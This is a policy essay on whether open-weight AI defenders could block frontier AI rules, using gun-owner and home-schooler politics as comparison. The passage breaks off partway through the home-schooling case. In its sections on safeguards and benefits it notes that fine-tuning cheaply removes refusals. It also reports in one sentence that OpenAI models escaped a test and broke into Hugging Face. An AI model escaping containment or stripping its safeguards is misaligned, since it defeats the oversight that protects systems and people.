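# Can open-weight AI advocates limit frontier AI regulation the way gun owners and home-schoolers limited theirs?

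## Open-weight models, their defenders and the rules in dispute

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns an input, such as a question, into a useful output. A developer that keeps its weights private can sell access to the model and decide who uses it, but once it publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without its permission.

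Much of the AI safety law under discussion in the United States is written for developers who keep control of their models. It mainly targets frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available, which lawmakers usually define by training computation or tested ability. Some of these rules would come close to a ban if they covered published weights, and the people who depend on such weights have begun to resist. Gun owners and home-schooling parents have won fights over legislation against opponents who outnumbered them but cared less. Can the defenders of open-weight models do the same to frontier AI regulation, and if so, which rules could they stop and which would pass anyway?

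### What a release gives away

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next levels, the public can use it through an app or through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, without releasing the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer makes the weights available to download. A fully open release adds the training data and code and drops restrictions on use, which is closer to what programmers mean by "open source". People often use that term for both kinds of release, though Meta's Llama models, for example, come with licence conditions and without training code.

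Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, offers its 2.8-trillion-parameter model *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* for download under its own licence on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The files of its predecessor, Kimi K3, which has the same number of parameters, total about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. K3's licence allows downloading, private hosting and fine-tuning, but it requires credit in large consumer products and a separate agreement from high-revenue firms that resell the model as a service.

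Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* how Meta learned this by accident. Meta announced the first Llama on 24 February 2023 for approved researchers and officials only, and by 3 March the weights had leaked. It at first tried to have the copies taken down, and in July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere. Similarly, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

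Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Monitoring, filters on requests and answers, and bans on abusive accounts require control of the servers, so they disappear on release, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. Other safeguards, chiefly the refusal of harmful requests, are trained into the model, and further training can undo them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that a few dozen examples and some minutes are enough. An attacker may not even need to retrain the model. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, reports that this Chinese open-weight model, unmodified, never refused in ten tasks that involved building software exploits.

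Gomes objects that closed models can also be stripped of their safety training. Researchers did this to one of OpenAI's models through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. The objection is valid but incomplete, because a company can screen or withdraw a fine-tuning service but cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one precaution that still works, at least partly, after a model's release. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, cutting hacking data before it released the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

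### How far behind the frontier

By the broadest recent measure, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to find when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

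This kind of lag grows daily until the next open release. Kimi's had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. The lag is not obviously shrinking. At launch, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

The true gap may be larger. Raschka notes that companies may have stronger models they haven't released. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. CAISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2. Its developer placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, which no developer could have trained on.

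The case for regulation depends most on hacking ability, where open-weight models lag by more than three months. In tests done before Kimi K3's weights were released in July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in an October finding listed in its *Open-weight models*. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed systems, before similar abilities spread without safeguards.

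### Benefits, dangers and marginal risk

Defenders of open-weight models argue first that they give users control. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient data to a supplier, and no supplier can alter or retire the model it relies on. Outsiders can examine the model for flaws and adapt it to uses its maker would never have found profitable, such as serving speakers of a minority language. Gomes adds that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs, so for much of the world a downloaded model is the most practical route to AI that no foreign company can switch off. If rich countries restrict such models, he argues, demand will move to places that nobody monitors.

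The counterargument is that developers can neither see nor stop people who misuse open-weight models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Low prices help attackers as well as start-ups. In AISI's simulated network attack, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

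People disagree about whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. When OpenAI's models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the company used an open-weight Chinese model to analyse the attack because leading American closed models had refused to process the data. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can then stop millions. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The episode shows that open weights can be useful in an emergency, but not which side gains more from them over a year.

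A Stanford-led policy brief of 2023 proposed making such arguments more exact by assessing a release's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already make possible. The brief found little evidence of such added danger, and advocates of openness have relied on the concept ever since.

The weakness of the marginal-risk test is that its baseline rises with each release. Once a capable model is in circulation, the next one looks harmless by comparison. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increments can compound. If each release raised the existing risk by a tenth, every one might pass as tolerable, yet after eight the risk would have more than doubled. The test is sensible for a single release, but it is a poor basis for policy because a policy has to cover the whole series.

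### The rules in dispute

**Approval before release.** *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give the federal government a veto over model releases. The government could recover from wrongly approving a closed model, because the company can open access gradually, watch what happens and withdraw the model if necessary. Approval of an open-weight model is a single decision that covers every later copy and modified version, so a cautious official has good reason to refuse.

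**Mandatory testing** is a milder demand. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI itself has asked Congress for it. Testers can judge a closed model as customers use it, with its filters in place. For an open-weight model, they have to assume that somebody will strip the safeguards, so they should first strip them themselves and train the model to do harm. OpenAI did something like this with its own open-weight models in 2025. The same model could therefore pass if it were offered as a closed service but fail if its weights were released. Testing is also harder to afford for a university or small laboratory that gives its model away.

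**Liability for modified versions.** Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier to sue developers. A company that sells access has a contract with each customer and can keep records of what the customer did, but a company that publishes weights could be held liable for the actions of people it has never dealt with. Lawmakers might instead hold the modifier responsible, but the size of a modification is a bad guide to whether it matters. European Union guidelines give the modifier a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, and Gomes observes that removing safeguards takes too little computation to qualify.

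After the Hugging Face break-in, House members proposed a "kill switch" bill. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as giving the government authority to shut down or restrict risky models. A closed developer can comply by turning off its servers, but an open developer can't shut down copies that others have already downloaded. A duty to shut down every copy would therefore ban open release in effect, while a duty limited to copies under the developer's control would require almost nothing of an open developer. Orders to hosting sites and cloud companies would be a middle option, though they would stop careless users more readily than determined ones.

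**Limits on foreign models and on distillation.** Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The practice is common, but American officials accuse Chinese developers of doing it covertly and on an industrial scale, and in July 2026 the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. The closed American companies whose outputs others copy stand to gain from a crackdown. American users would bear much of the harm from restricting Chinese models, because the best open-weight model is Chinese. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress has also considered a milder measure, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

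Exemptions can lighten any of these burdens. The European Union exempts the makers of free and open-source models from two of the four core duties it places on general-purpose AI developers. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A compute threshold lets a legislature treat Kimi K3.1 Pro differently from a hobbyist's small model, even though both are open-weight.

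### Who would defend open weights

The open-model constituency consists of the people and organisations that would act politically to keep open-weight models legal and easy to release. It includes four overlapping groups: hobbyists; professional developers and start-ups; researchers and civil-liberties organisations; and companies that publish weights or sell hardware.

Hobbyists run models at home with programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, and share altered versions. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. A rule confined to the frontier would not affect most of what hobbyists use today, since a model with trillions of parameters is far too large for a home computer. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year or less. Restricting frontier weights could affect hobbyists later by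 slowing the supply of these smaller models.

Professional developers and start-ups have money at stake. Björkegren cites two studies that found open-weight models 70 to 90% cheaper to use than closed models of equal ability. Nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, asked the Trump administration in a July 2026 letter not to cut off Chinese open-weight models.

Researchers and civil-liberties organisations make up the third group. The researchers need weights to study what happens inside a model, which an API seldom permits. Despite its warnings, AISI relies on open weights for some of its own safety work. The civil-liberties organisations are concerned with privacy and free expression. When a person runs a model at home, no company or government receives a record of the conversation.

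The last group consists of companies that publish weights, such as Meta and the French firm Mistral, or that sell the hardware to run them, above all Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive publicised an industry letter against "premature restrictions" in July 2026. This group has by far the most money, and its interests do not always match those of the other groups. For example, a start-up that runs Kimi and an American company that publishes a rival model would both oppose a licensing bill, but they could easily disagree about a ban on Chinese weights.

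## How an intense minority can defeat a majority

The defenders of open-weight models are a small part of the American electorate, even with all four groups combined. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s that such a small group can still win. Most citizens have no settled view on most issues, so a politician may have more to fear from the few who will base their vote on a bill than from the many who merely approve of it.

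### Issue publics

The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of an issue public in a 1964 essay, in a passage that later scholars often forgot, according to *Issue Publics* (Ryan and Ehlinger, 2023). Converse used interviews that asked the same Americans the same questions three times over four years. Many people changed sides between interviews on whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power. Their changes almost perfectly fit a model in which one group never changed its mind and everyone else answered as if by tossing a coin.

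Converse concluded that the people who answered as if tossing a coin had no real opinion on the subject. The rest were its issue public, the minority of citizens who follow an issue closely and hold firm views on it. On housing and power, they made up less than 20% of the electorate. He also sketched the issue publics for seven other questions, and none included a clear majority. These groups overlapped less than one might expect. Someone with firm views on race policy might have none on foreign aid, and vice versa.

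Badly worded questions could have produced the same instability. To check this, Converse looked at people who had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that topic were much more stable, so the questions worked well enough for people who cared about it.

Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, reported that citizens who consider an issue personally important think about it often, see presidential candidates as far apart on it, choose between them partly because of it and rarely change their minds about it. Most Americans belong to very few of these issue publics, and which ones they belong to depends on their interests, values and the groups they identify with. More recently, Ryan and Ehlinger used a new method of measurement and found that issue publics exist but are smaller and narrower than scholars had assumed. Estimates of their size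 from general surveys are therefore likely to be too high.

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl asked what should happen in a democracy when a minority wants its way far more passionately than the majority wants the opposite. A simple vote counts everyone equally, however strongly they feel. Dahl partly blamed this problem for the American Civil War, according to *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill, 2022). The problem is hard to solve by asking people how much they care, because they may not know, and those who do know have a reason to exaggerate.

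### The arithmetic of siding with a minority

Elections give some weight to intensity even though nobody designed them to. Suppose a politician has to vote on a bill that some of her constituents favour and others oppose. A certain fraction of each side will choose between candidates on this issue alone. They are single-issue voters, and everyone else will judge her on the economy, her party or her character. She gains by siding with the minority when

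*minority's share × fraction of it that votes on the issue > majority's share × fraction of it that votes on the issue.*

Suppose 30% of voters oppose the bill and 70% favour it. If 20% of the opponents but only 3% of the supporters will choose a candidate based on the bill, those opponents make up 6% of the electorate and those supporters 2.1%. Siding with the opponents therefore gains a politician 3.9 points more than siding with the supporters, although supporters outnumber opponents by more than two to one.

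By the same formula, a minority opposed by 70% of the electorate must vote on the issue at more than 2.3 times the majority's rate to win, and one opposed by 90% must vote on it at more than nine times the majority's rate. In the example, the minority would lose its advantage if the majority's rate rose from 3% to about 8.6%, or if the minority shrank to 13% of the electorate and neither group's rate changed.

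The fractions should include only people whose votes could change. However strongly a gun owner feels about gun control, he gives a Democratic senator no reason to oppose it if he would never vote for a Democrat. Voters must also find out what the politician did, which members of an issue public are more likely to do, especially if an organisation tells them.

### Why the larger side stays quiet

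The majority could in principle reverse the result by caring a little more or by organising, but it often doesn't. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a favourable law, all its members benefit, including those who did nothing to get it. Each member is therefore tempted to leave the work to the others. The temptation is stronger in larger groups, where one person's effort matters less and nobody notices if it is missing.

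A rule might cost ten firms $1 million each and save twenty million people $1 each. The public would gain twice as much as the firms would lose. But every firm would have good reason to pay a lobbyist to fight the rule, while hardly anyone would write a letter to save a dollar.

The advantage Olson described belongs to groups with few members, but a political minority may have millions. Gun owners are as tempted to leave the work to others as supporters of gun control are. Olson argued that large groups can organise if they offer something only members receive, such as insurance or a magazine, and then use the members' dues and names for politics.

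The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their burdens and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many. When a few people benefit and the burden is spread thinly, the beneficiaries usually get their way because nobody else finds it worth objecting. Safety rules tend to do the opposite, burdening an identifiable few and spreading the benefits over everyone. Wilson thought such rules could pass, but generally only when a skilled advocate or a scandal roused the public. When both burdens and benefits are concentrated, two organised groups compete over the policy.

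Kennedy, who writes a blog on public affairs, gives an example from Indiana. In 2007 reformers tried to move the remaining duties of the state's townships, mainly poor relief and some fire departments, to the counties. Polls showed that a large majority supported the change, but the attempt failed. Kennedy attributes this to salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Hardly any voters would choose a legislator because of townships, except presumably those whose jobs depended on them.

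The contest can also continue after a law passes. The economist Joseph McMurray models politics as a tug of war in which citizens pull policy their way through any kind of effort. The losers may go to court, lobby for a new law or refuse to comply. All of these favour people who are willing to keep trying after everyone else has stopped.

### Senators close to an election

In the best-known case, most Americans wanted stricter gun laws, but Congress did not pass them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser named this the "gun-control paradox" in 1978. It recurred after a gunman murdered twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012. Polls found about 90% support for wider background checks on gun buyers, but the Manchin–Toomey amendment, which would have required checks on private sales at gun shows and online, failed in the Senate in April 2013.

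Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019) modeled such cases in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* and tested the model on senators' votes. The model's main quantity is the size of one single-issue minority multiplied by its intensity, minus the same product for the opposing minority. This is close to the vote condition above, but it leaves out the indifferent majority because the economists assume that majority gives the issue no weight.

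A senator in the model wants to win re-election but also has her own views, and voters remember her recent votes better than her old ones. Suppose siding with gun owners is worth 4 points to her among voters who remember it, and she would give up 2 points to vote as she believes. If 30% remember a vote from early in her term, siding with gun owners is worth only 1.2 points, so she follows her beliefs. If 80% remember a late vote, it is worth 3.2 points and she gives in. She would give in from the start if the minority were much stronger and never if it were much weaker, so the model predicts a change of behaviour only where the minority is of intermediate size.

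Senate terms make it possible to test this, because senators serve six years and a third of them face re-election every two years. At any vote, some are close to an election and others are not. The economists compared these two groups, counting the last two years of a term as close to re-election. They also compared individual senators with themselves at different points in their terms, in case the senators facing election happened to be unusual. They took their lists of votes from organisations campaigning on each issue.

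| Issue | Votes studied | Who shifted near re-election | Shift between senators | Shift within the same senator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 15, from 1994 to 2012 | Democrats, towards gun owners | 7.0 to 8.5 points | About 10 points |
| Environment | 397, from 1971 to 2012 | Republicans, towards regulation | 1.7 to 2.2 points | 1.3 to 1.4 points |
| Abortion | 51, from 1997 to 2012 | Neither party | No significant shift | No significant shift |

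Each shift is a change in the probability that a senator votes the minority's way. Abortion is a useful comparison because both sides have passionate single-issue voters. A senator who changed her vote would lose about as many of these voters as she gained, and, as expected, senators of both parties kept to their positions.

Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, is an example of this pattern. He sided with gun owners only once in the sample, in 2008, on the only gun vote that fell in the last two years of one of his terms.

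If fear of losing office explains the shift, senators who are about to retire should not show it. Among Democrats voting on guns, those seeking re-election became 8 to 12 points more favourable to gun owners, while those retiring did not shift significantly. This is weak evidence by itself, because only 14 of the 83 senators in the gun sample were retiring and the estimates for them are very imprecise. The environmental votes provide a better test, because 62 of the 178 senators were retiring. Republicans seeking re-election became almost 3 points more pro-environment as the election approached, while retirees and senators with very safe seats did not change.

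The study also tested whether the size of the minority matters. For guns, it measured this by the number of subscriptions per thousand inhabitants to two National Rifle Association (NRA) magazines. (Members receive one of them by default on joining, which is the kind of benefit Olson had in mind.) Democrats shifted towards gun owners only in states with a middling subscription rate.

The results support the theory, but the measured effect would change few laws. With about 50 Democrats in the Senate, some 17 would be near re-election at any time, and an 8-point shift among them would change one or two votes. That could decide a close bill, but not one six votes short, as Manchin–Toomey was. Gun owners' true influence may be larger, because the method misses senators who side with them throughout their terms. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the estimate is based on only 15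 gun votes.

In a column for VoxEU (2013), the same economists reported that an earlier version of their statistical model would have correctly predicted 93 of 99 votes on Manchin–Toomey, leaving out the majority leader, who voted no for procedural reasons. Party alone would have predicted 91, since only four Republicans and four Democrats among the 99 broke with their parties. Still, three of those four Democrats held seats that were up for election in 2014.

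Money is another possible explanation. The column reports that senators who received more money from gun-rights groups voted with those groups more often, but that the effect of an approaching election remained after the economists accounted for this. Bouton and colleagues add that spending on gun lobbying is about 2% of lobbying spending on either finance or health.

### How politicians learn who cares

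A politician can learn from a poll which side her constituents are on, but it is harder to learn which of them will base their vote on the issue. Seth Hill's theory is about how those voters convince her that they will. His formal model has two candidates who want only votes and three voters, two on one side of an issue and one on the other. Each voter cares either a little, scored as 1, or a lot, scored as some number above 2. Both candidates side with the lone voter if they believe he cares at least as much as the other two combined.

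A voter who cares intensely about a policy can't prove it to politicians by saying so, since anybody could. He has to do something that a lukewarm voter would find too much trouble, such as giving money, volunteering or sitting through public meetings. In one equilibrium of the model, only a passionate minority does this, and the burden of the effort has to equal the policy's value to a lukewarm voter. This works only if fewer than about three in ten voters are passionate. In another equilibrium, the passionate members of the majority act too, and each person can then do less.

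*Model Extensions*, a chapter of Hill's book *Frustrated Majorities* (2022), shows that the result does not depend on a two-to-one majority. A minority of any size may win if it cares enough. But large groups face Olson's free-rider problem again, because one more letter will not change a senator's mind. Hill's article suggests that candidates might regard a group as intense only if every member acts, so one member's inaction would undermine the whole group's case. No real politician judges groups that way, so an organisation that gets enough members to write is a more believable solution.

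Hill does not regard a minority's victory as a failure of democracy. In his model, political action that takes time, effort or money makes the majority worse off, but it raises voters' total welfare if the minority cares more than five times as much as the majority.

Hill's *Politicians Side with Intense Minorities* (2022) applies the theory to two cases. The first is gun control after Sandy Hook, where Hill finds that an intense minority appears to have shown its opposition to new laws through action that required sacrifice. The second is federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, which scientists obtain by destroying human embryos. President George W. Bush restricted the funding in 2001. Hill finds that majorities supported the funding, yet the policy remained strict for most of the decade.

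The stem-cell case fits the theory less neatly than the gun case. In July 2006, Congress voted to expand the funding, as most of the public wanted, but Bush vetoed the bill. The House then voted 235 to 193 to override him, short of the two-thirds it needed. Bush could not run for president again, so his own convictions, or loyalty to his party's religious supporters, explain the veto better than a need for votes. The minority won because it had an ally at a veto point, a stage in lawmaking where somebody can stop a proposal.

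One legislator's change of position does suggest that electoral calculation mattered elsewhere. David Dreier, a Republican congressman from California, consistently voted to ban federal funding for the research until his district supported it in a state referendum. He then voted for federal funding. Some conservative colleagues held this against him when he was a candidate for a leadership post, so an intense minority can also punish a politician within his party.

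### Is the majority real, and is the minority more intense?

The polls behind such stories may be misleading. On stem cells, EPPC (2008), a page from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, notes that one campaign claimed seven in ten Americans wanted to end restrictions on funding, while the Catholic bishops cited a poll in which six in ten opposed funding altogether. Many respondents probably had no settled opinion, like the people Converse described as answering as if by coin toss, and were swayed by the wording of the question.

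Support for gun laws also shrinks when people vote on them. Nate Cohn of the New York Times compared national polls with the results of ballot measures on background checks in four states, according to The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence. In Washington in 2014, 59% voted for the measure, 22 points less than the polls implied. In Nevada in 2016, 50% did, 36 points less than implied. The results in all four states closely matched the party split in the 2016 presidential election.

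Bouton and colleagues point out that ballot measures are also an imperfect gauge of public opinion, because single-issue voters are more likely to turn out and the wording can sway people. But turnout can hardly explain 36 points in a presidential election year. It seems more likely that many people who tell a pollster they support background checks reconsider once their party opposes a particular law.

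This reduces the paradox but doesn't remove it. If the real split is 59 to 41, the minority needs to vote on the issue at only about 1.4 times the majority's rate, so its victory is much easier to explain. The objection is serious for anyone who infers a group's intensity from the failure of a popular bill, because the bill may have been less popular than it seemed.

Survey results also differ on which side of the gun issue feels more strongly. The political scientist John Sides, writing in the Washington Monthly, summarises polls from 1978 and 2011, used by Schuman, on whether buying a gun should require a police permit. Majorities favoured the permit both times. Supporters felt as strongly as opponents in 1978 and, if anything, more strongly in 2011. Opponents were slightly more likely to say the issue was important to their vote in congressional elections. They were far more likely to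 have written to an official or given money to an organisation, and this gap had grown by 2011.

The small difference in stated importance would not be enough for the minority to win. In a February 2022 CNN poll cited by The Trace, 45% of Republican-leaning voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote, against 40% of Democratic-leaning ones. If a bill's opponents and supporters differed by no more than this, and the opponents were 30% of voters, then opponents who called the issue extremely important would make up 13.5% of all voters, and supporters who did so would make up 28%. The theory therefore has to rely on behaviour. Schuman concludes that the opponents' record of action matters more than anyone's feelings, and Hill's model gives a reason, which is that action is the evidence a politician can trust. However, writing a letter is not the same as changing one's vote, and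 none of these questions directly measures whether people change their votes.

Goidel, Davis and Gaddie (2023), reviewing *Frustrated Majorities*, also object that politicians often misjudge what their constituents want, so they may side with a minority because they have mistaken it for the majority. They add that institutions such as legislative districts frustrate majorities too, and ask whether anyone can measure intensity well enough to predict a minority's victory instead of explaining it afterwards. Hill replies that candidates would sometimes side with a minority even if they knew exactly what everybody wanted and how strongly they wanted it. He adds that candidates will side with an apathetic majority if the minority is too small or not intense enough.

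His reply does not solve the problem of prediction. The Manchin–Toomey amendment shows why that matters. It won 54 votes in the Senate but failed because Senate rules require 60 to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority of senators block a bill. Intense opposition may have lost it a few votes, but without the filibuster it would still have passed the Senate.

### A checklist for minority success

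Seven conditions that can be checked before a fight over legislation help predict whether a minority will win it. A minority does not need all seven, since an ally with a veto can make up for a shortage of votes, but one that lacks most of them will probably lose.

1. **Size.** The group needs enough members in places where politicians could lose their seats. A large national membership is of little use if most of it lives in safe states.
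2. **Unequal intensity.** Its members must vote on the issue at a rate that outweighs their smaller numbers. A passionate group on the other side can cancel the advantage, as on abortion.
3. **Single-issue voting.** Members have to be willing to abandon a candidate they would otherwise support. Angry people who always vote for the same party don't count.
4. **Organisation.** Somebody has to tell members how their representatives voted and give them a reason to act when they could leave it to others.
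5. **Low salience for everyone else.** The majority must go on voting about other things. Since a small rise in its attention can reverse the arithmetic, this is the condition that a disaster is most likely to upset.
6. **Veto points.** With a filibuster, 41 senators can block most bills. With a president on its side, the group needs only a little over a third of either chamber.
7. **A favourable status quo.** Veto points help people who want to stop a change. The opponents of stem-cell research already had Bush's restrictions in place by 2006 and needed only to prevent a new law, whereas a minority that wants a new law must win at every stage.

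## What gun owners and home-schoolers won and lost

About a third of American adults own a gun, while home-schooling parents teach about one child in thirty. Both groups have defeated proposals backed by a president, a committee majority or most of the public. They have also lost several times, and the laws that passed over their objections have much in common.

### How the NRA organised gun owners

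Union veterans of the Civil War founded the NRA in 1871 to improve marksmanship. For much of the twentieth century it worked closely with the government, which supplied its affiliated clubs with army rifles and ammunition. In *Firepower*, the political scientist Matthew Lacombe (2021) calls this the NRA's quasi-governmental phase and distinguishes it from a later partisan phase, when it allied itself with the Republican Party. The clubs and shooting courses, which existed decades before that alliance, gave the NRA regular contact with its supporters about something other than politics, which most lobbies lack.

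More than a million people a year take part in NRA firearms programmes, Lacombe writes in Good Authority's *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership* (2017). They learn to shoot and pick up the NRA's idea of what a gun owner is. To find out what that idea was, he studied 422 editorials on gun control that the NRA's main magazine, *American Rifleman*, published between 1930 and 2008. According to Northwestern IPR's *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners*, 80% of them promoted a shared identity that portrayed gun owners as law-abiding, patriotic average citizens and their opponents as fanatics or Communists. Nearly three-quarters presented gun laws as an attack on such citizens.

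Lacombe then read more than 3,200 letters about guns in four newspapers. Nearly two-thirds of the letters against gun control used the same language of identity as the NRA's editorials, often word for word, and their themes changed when the editorials' themes did. People who favour background checks seldom think of themselves as a community, and far fewer than half of the letters for gun control used any language of identity. Those that did mostly used it to portray the NRA as a villain.

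Owning a gun does not by itself make a person politically active. Lacombe and Howat measured how strongly people identified as gun owners and found that this identity predicted willingness to act against gun laws, independently of whether they owned a gun. The identity was stronger among people who had contact with the NRA or took part in social activities involving guns. This doesn't prove that the NRA created the identity, since committed owners are also more likely to join, and Lacombe accepts that the NRA borrowed themes from rural life and military service. But the findings suggest that the number of gun owners, or of people who have downloaded a model, is a poor guide to how many would fight regulation.

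The NRA uses its members' loyalty to pressure Congress by asking them to contact legislators when a bill comes up. It has printed such appeals in its magazine, *American Rifleman*, whose circulation the Columbia Journalism Review put at more than 1.9 million. Members' letters and calls far outnumbered those of gun-control supporters in the 1930s, the 1960s and 2013. Before elections, the NRA grades candidates from A+ to F and sends members the results, so they can vote against a legislator without following the debates. The political scientist Kristin Goss, quoted by Bouton and colleagues, concluded in 2006 that gun owners were well organised and would choose a candidate based only on gun control.

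### The background-check vote of 2013

After the Sandy Hook murders in December 2012, President Obama set up a task force, and campaigners pursued a ban on assault weapons, a ban on high-capacity magazines and wider background checks. They soon saw that neither ban could win enough votes in the Senate. That left the proposal to widen background checks. Licensed dealers already had to run them, but private sellers did not.

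Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, wrote a compromise amendment. Both had A grades from the NRA. The amendment exempted gifts and sales between relatives and prohibited a federal gun registry. The NRA opposed it anyway and warned senators that it would consider their votes when grading them.

On 11 April 2013 the Senate voted 68 to 31 to begin debate on the gun bill. Senate leaders then agreed that each amendment would need 60 votes, the number required to end a filibuster. On 17 April the Manchin–Toomey amendment failed, with 54 votes for and 46 against. Harry Reid, the majority leader, supported it but voted no because Senate rules let only a senator on the winning side ask for another vote. The other Democrats who voted no came from Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota, all states with many gun owners.

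Even if those four Democrats and Reid had voted yes, the amendment would have had only 59 votes. It needed at least one more Republican, and 41 of the 45 Republicans opposed it. The NRA's alliance with the Republican Party therefore mattered more than its influence over a few Democrats from rural states, even though those Democrats look like the senators who gave in to an intense minority. The senators from Alaska and Arkansas both lost their seats the following year despite siding with gun owners.

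Gun owners also lost a vote that day. An amendment requiring states to honour one another's concealed-carry permits won 57 votes, three more than background checks, but failed under the same rule. Gun owners lost less than their opponents did because existing law was acceptable to them.

### Federal gun laws that passed anyway

Congress passed the Brady Act in November 1993, more than six years after its sponsors first introduced it. The act required a background check and a wait of up to five days before a dealer could sell a handgun. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, and the bill had a persuasive champion in James Brady, the press secretary disabled in an assassination attempt on President Reagan. The NRA's allies still won a major concession. After five years, a computerised instant check would replace the waiting period.

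In May 1994 the House voted 216 to 214 to ban many semi-automatic assault weapons and magazines holding more than ten rounds. Democratic leaders put the ban into a crime bill worth about $30 billion, so that voting against it would also mean voting against money for police and prisons. The law let people keep the guns and magazines they already owned, and it expired after ten years. Because of the expiry date, supporters had to pass a new bill in 2004 to keep the ban, whereas gun owners would otherwise have had to pass one to repeal it. Congress let the ban lapse.

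Democrats lost 54 House seats and their majority two months after President Clinton signed the crime bill, which included an assault-weapons ban. Clinton gave the NRA much of the credit. Voters had other complaints, including his failed health-care plan, so it is hard to say how many seats Democrats lost because of the ban. But many Democrats blamed it and avoided gun control for years, so the NRA benefited whether or not they were right.

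The next major federal gun law came in June 2022. Within ten days that May, gunmen had killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The NRA opposed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, but the Senate passed it 65 to 33. The act lengthened background checks for buyers under 21, extended a gun ban to more people convicted of violence against a dating partner, and gave states money they could use for red-flag laws, which let courts order the removal of a dangerous person's guns. It also funded mental-health care and school safety.

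Manchin–Toomey failed even though the murders at Sandy Hook were just as shocking, so something other than horror must explain why this act passed. The 2022 act was narrower and did not require checks on all private sales. The NRA was also weaker after years of litigation over its executives' spending. Election timing helped too. Of the fifteen Republican senators who voted for the act, four were retiring and only two faced voters that year. The other nine had at least two years before their next election, which gave gun owners time to forget the vote. Bouton and colleagues had found that election timing affected only Democrats' votes on guns, but the 2022 vote suggests that Republicans may also respond to it when their leaders allow them a choice.

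### H.R. 6 and the telephone campaign

The home-schoolers' most famous victory took nine days. Early in 1994 George Miller, a California Democrat, added a clause in committee to H.R. 6, a $12.4 billion bill to renew federal aid to schools. The clause, which did not mention home schools, would have required any state that wanted the money to promise that, after July 1998, its school districts would certify that each full-time teacher "in schools under the jurisdiction of the agency" had a qualification in the subject taught.

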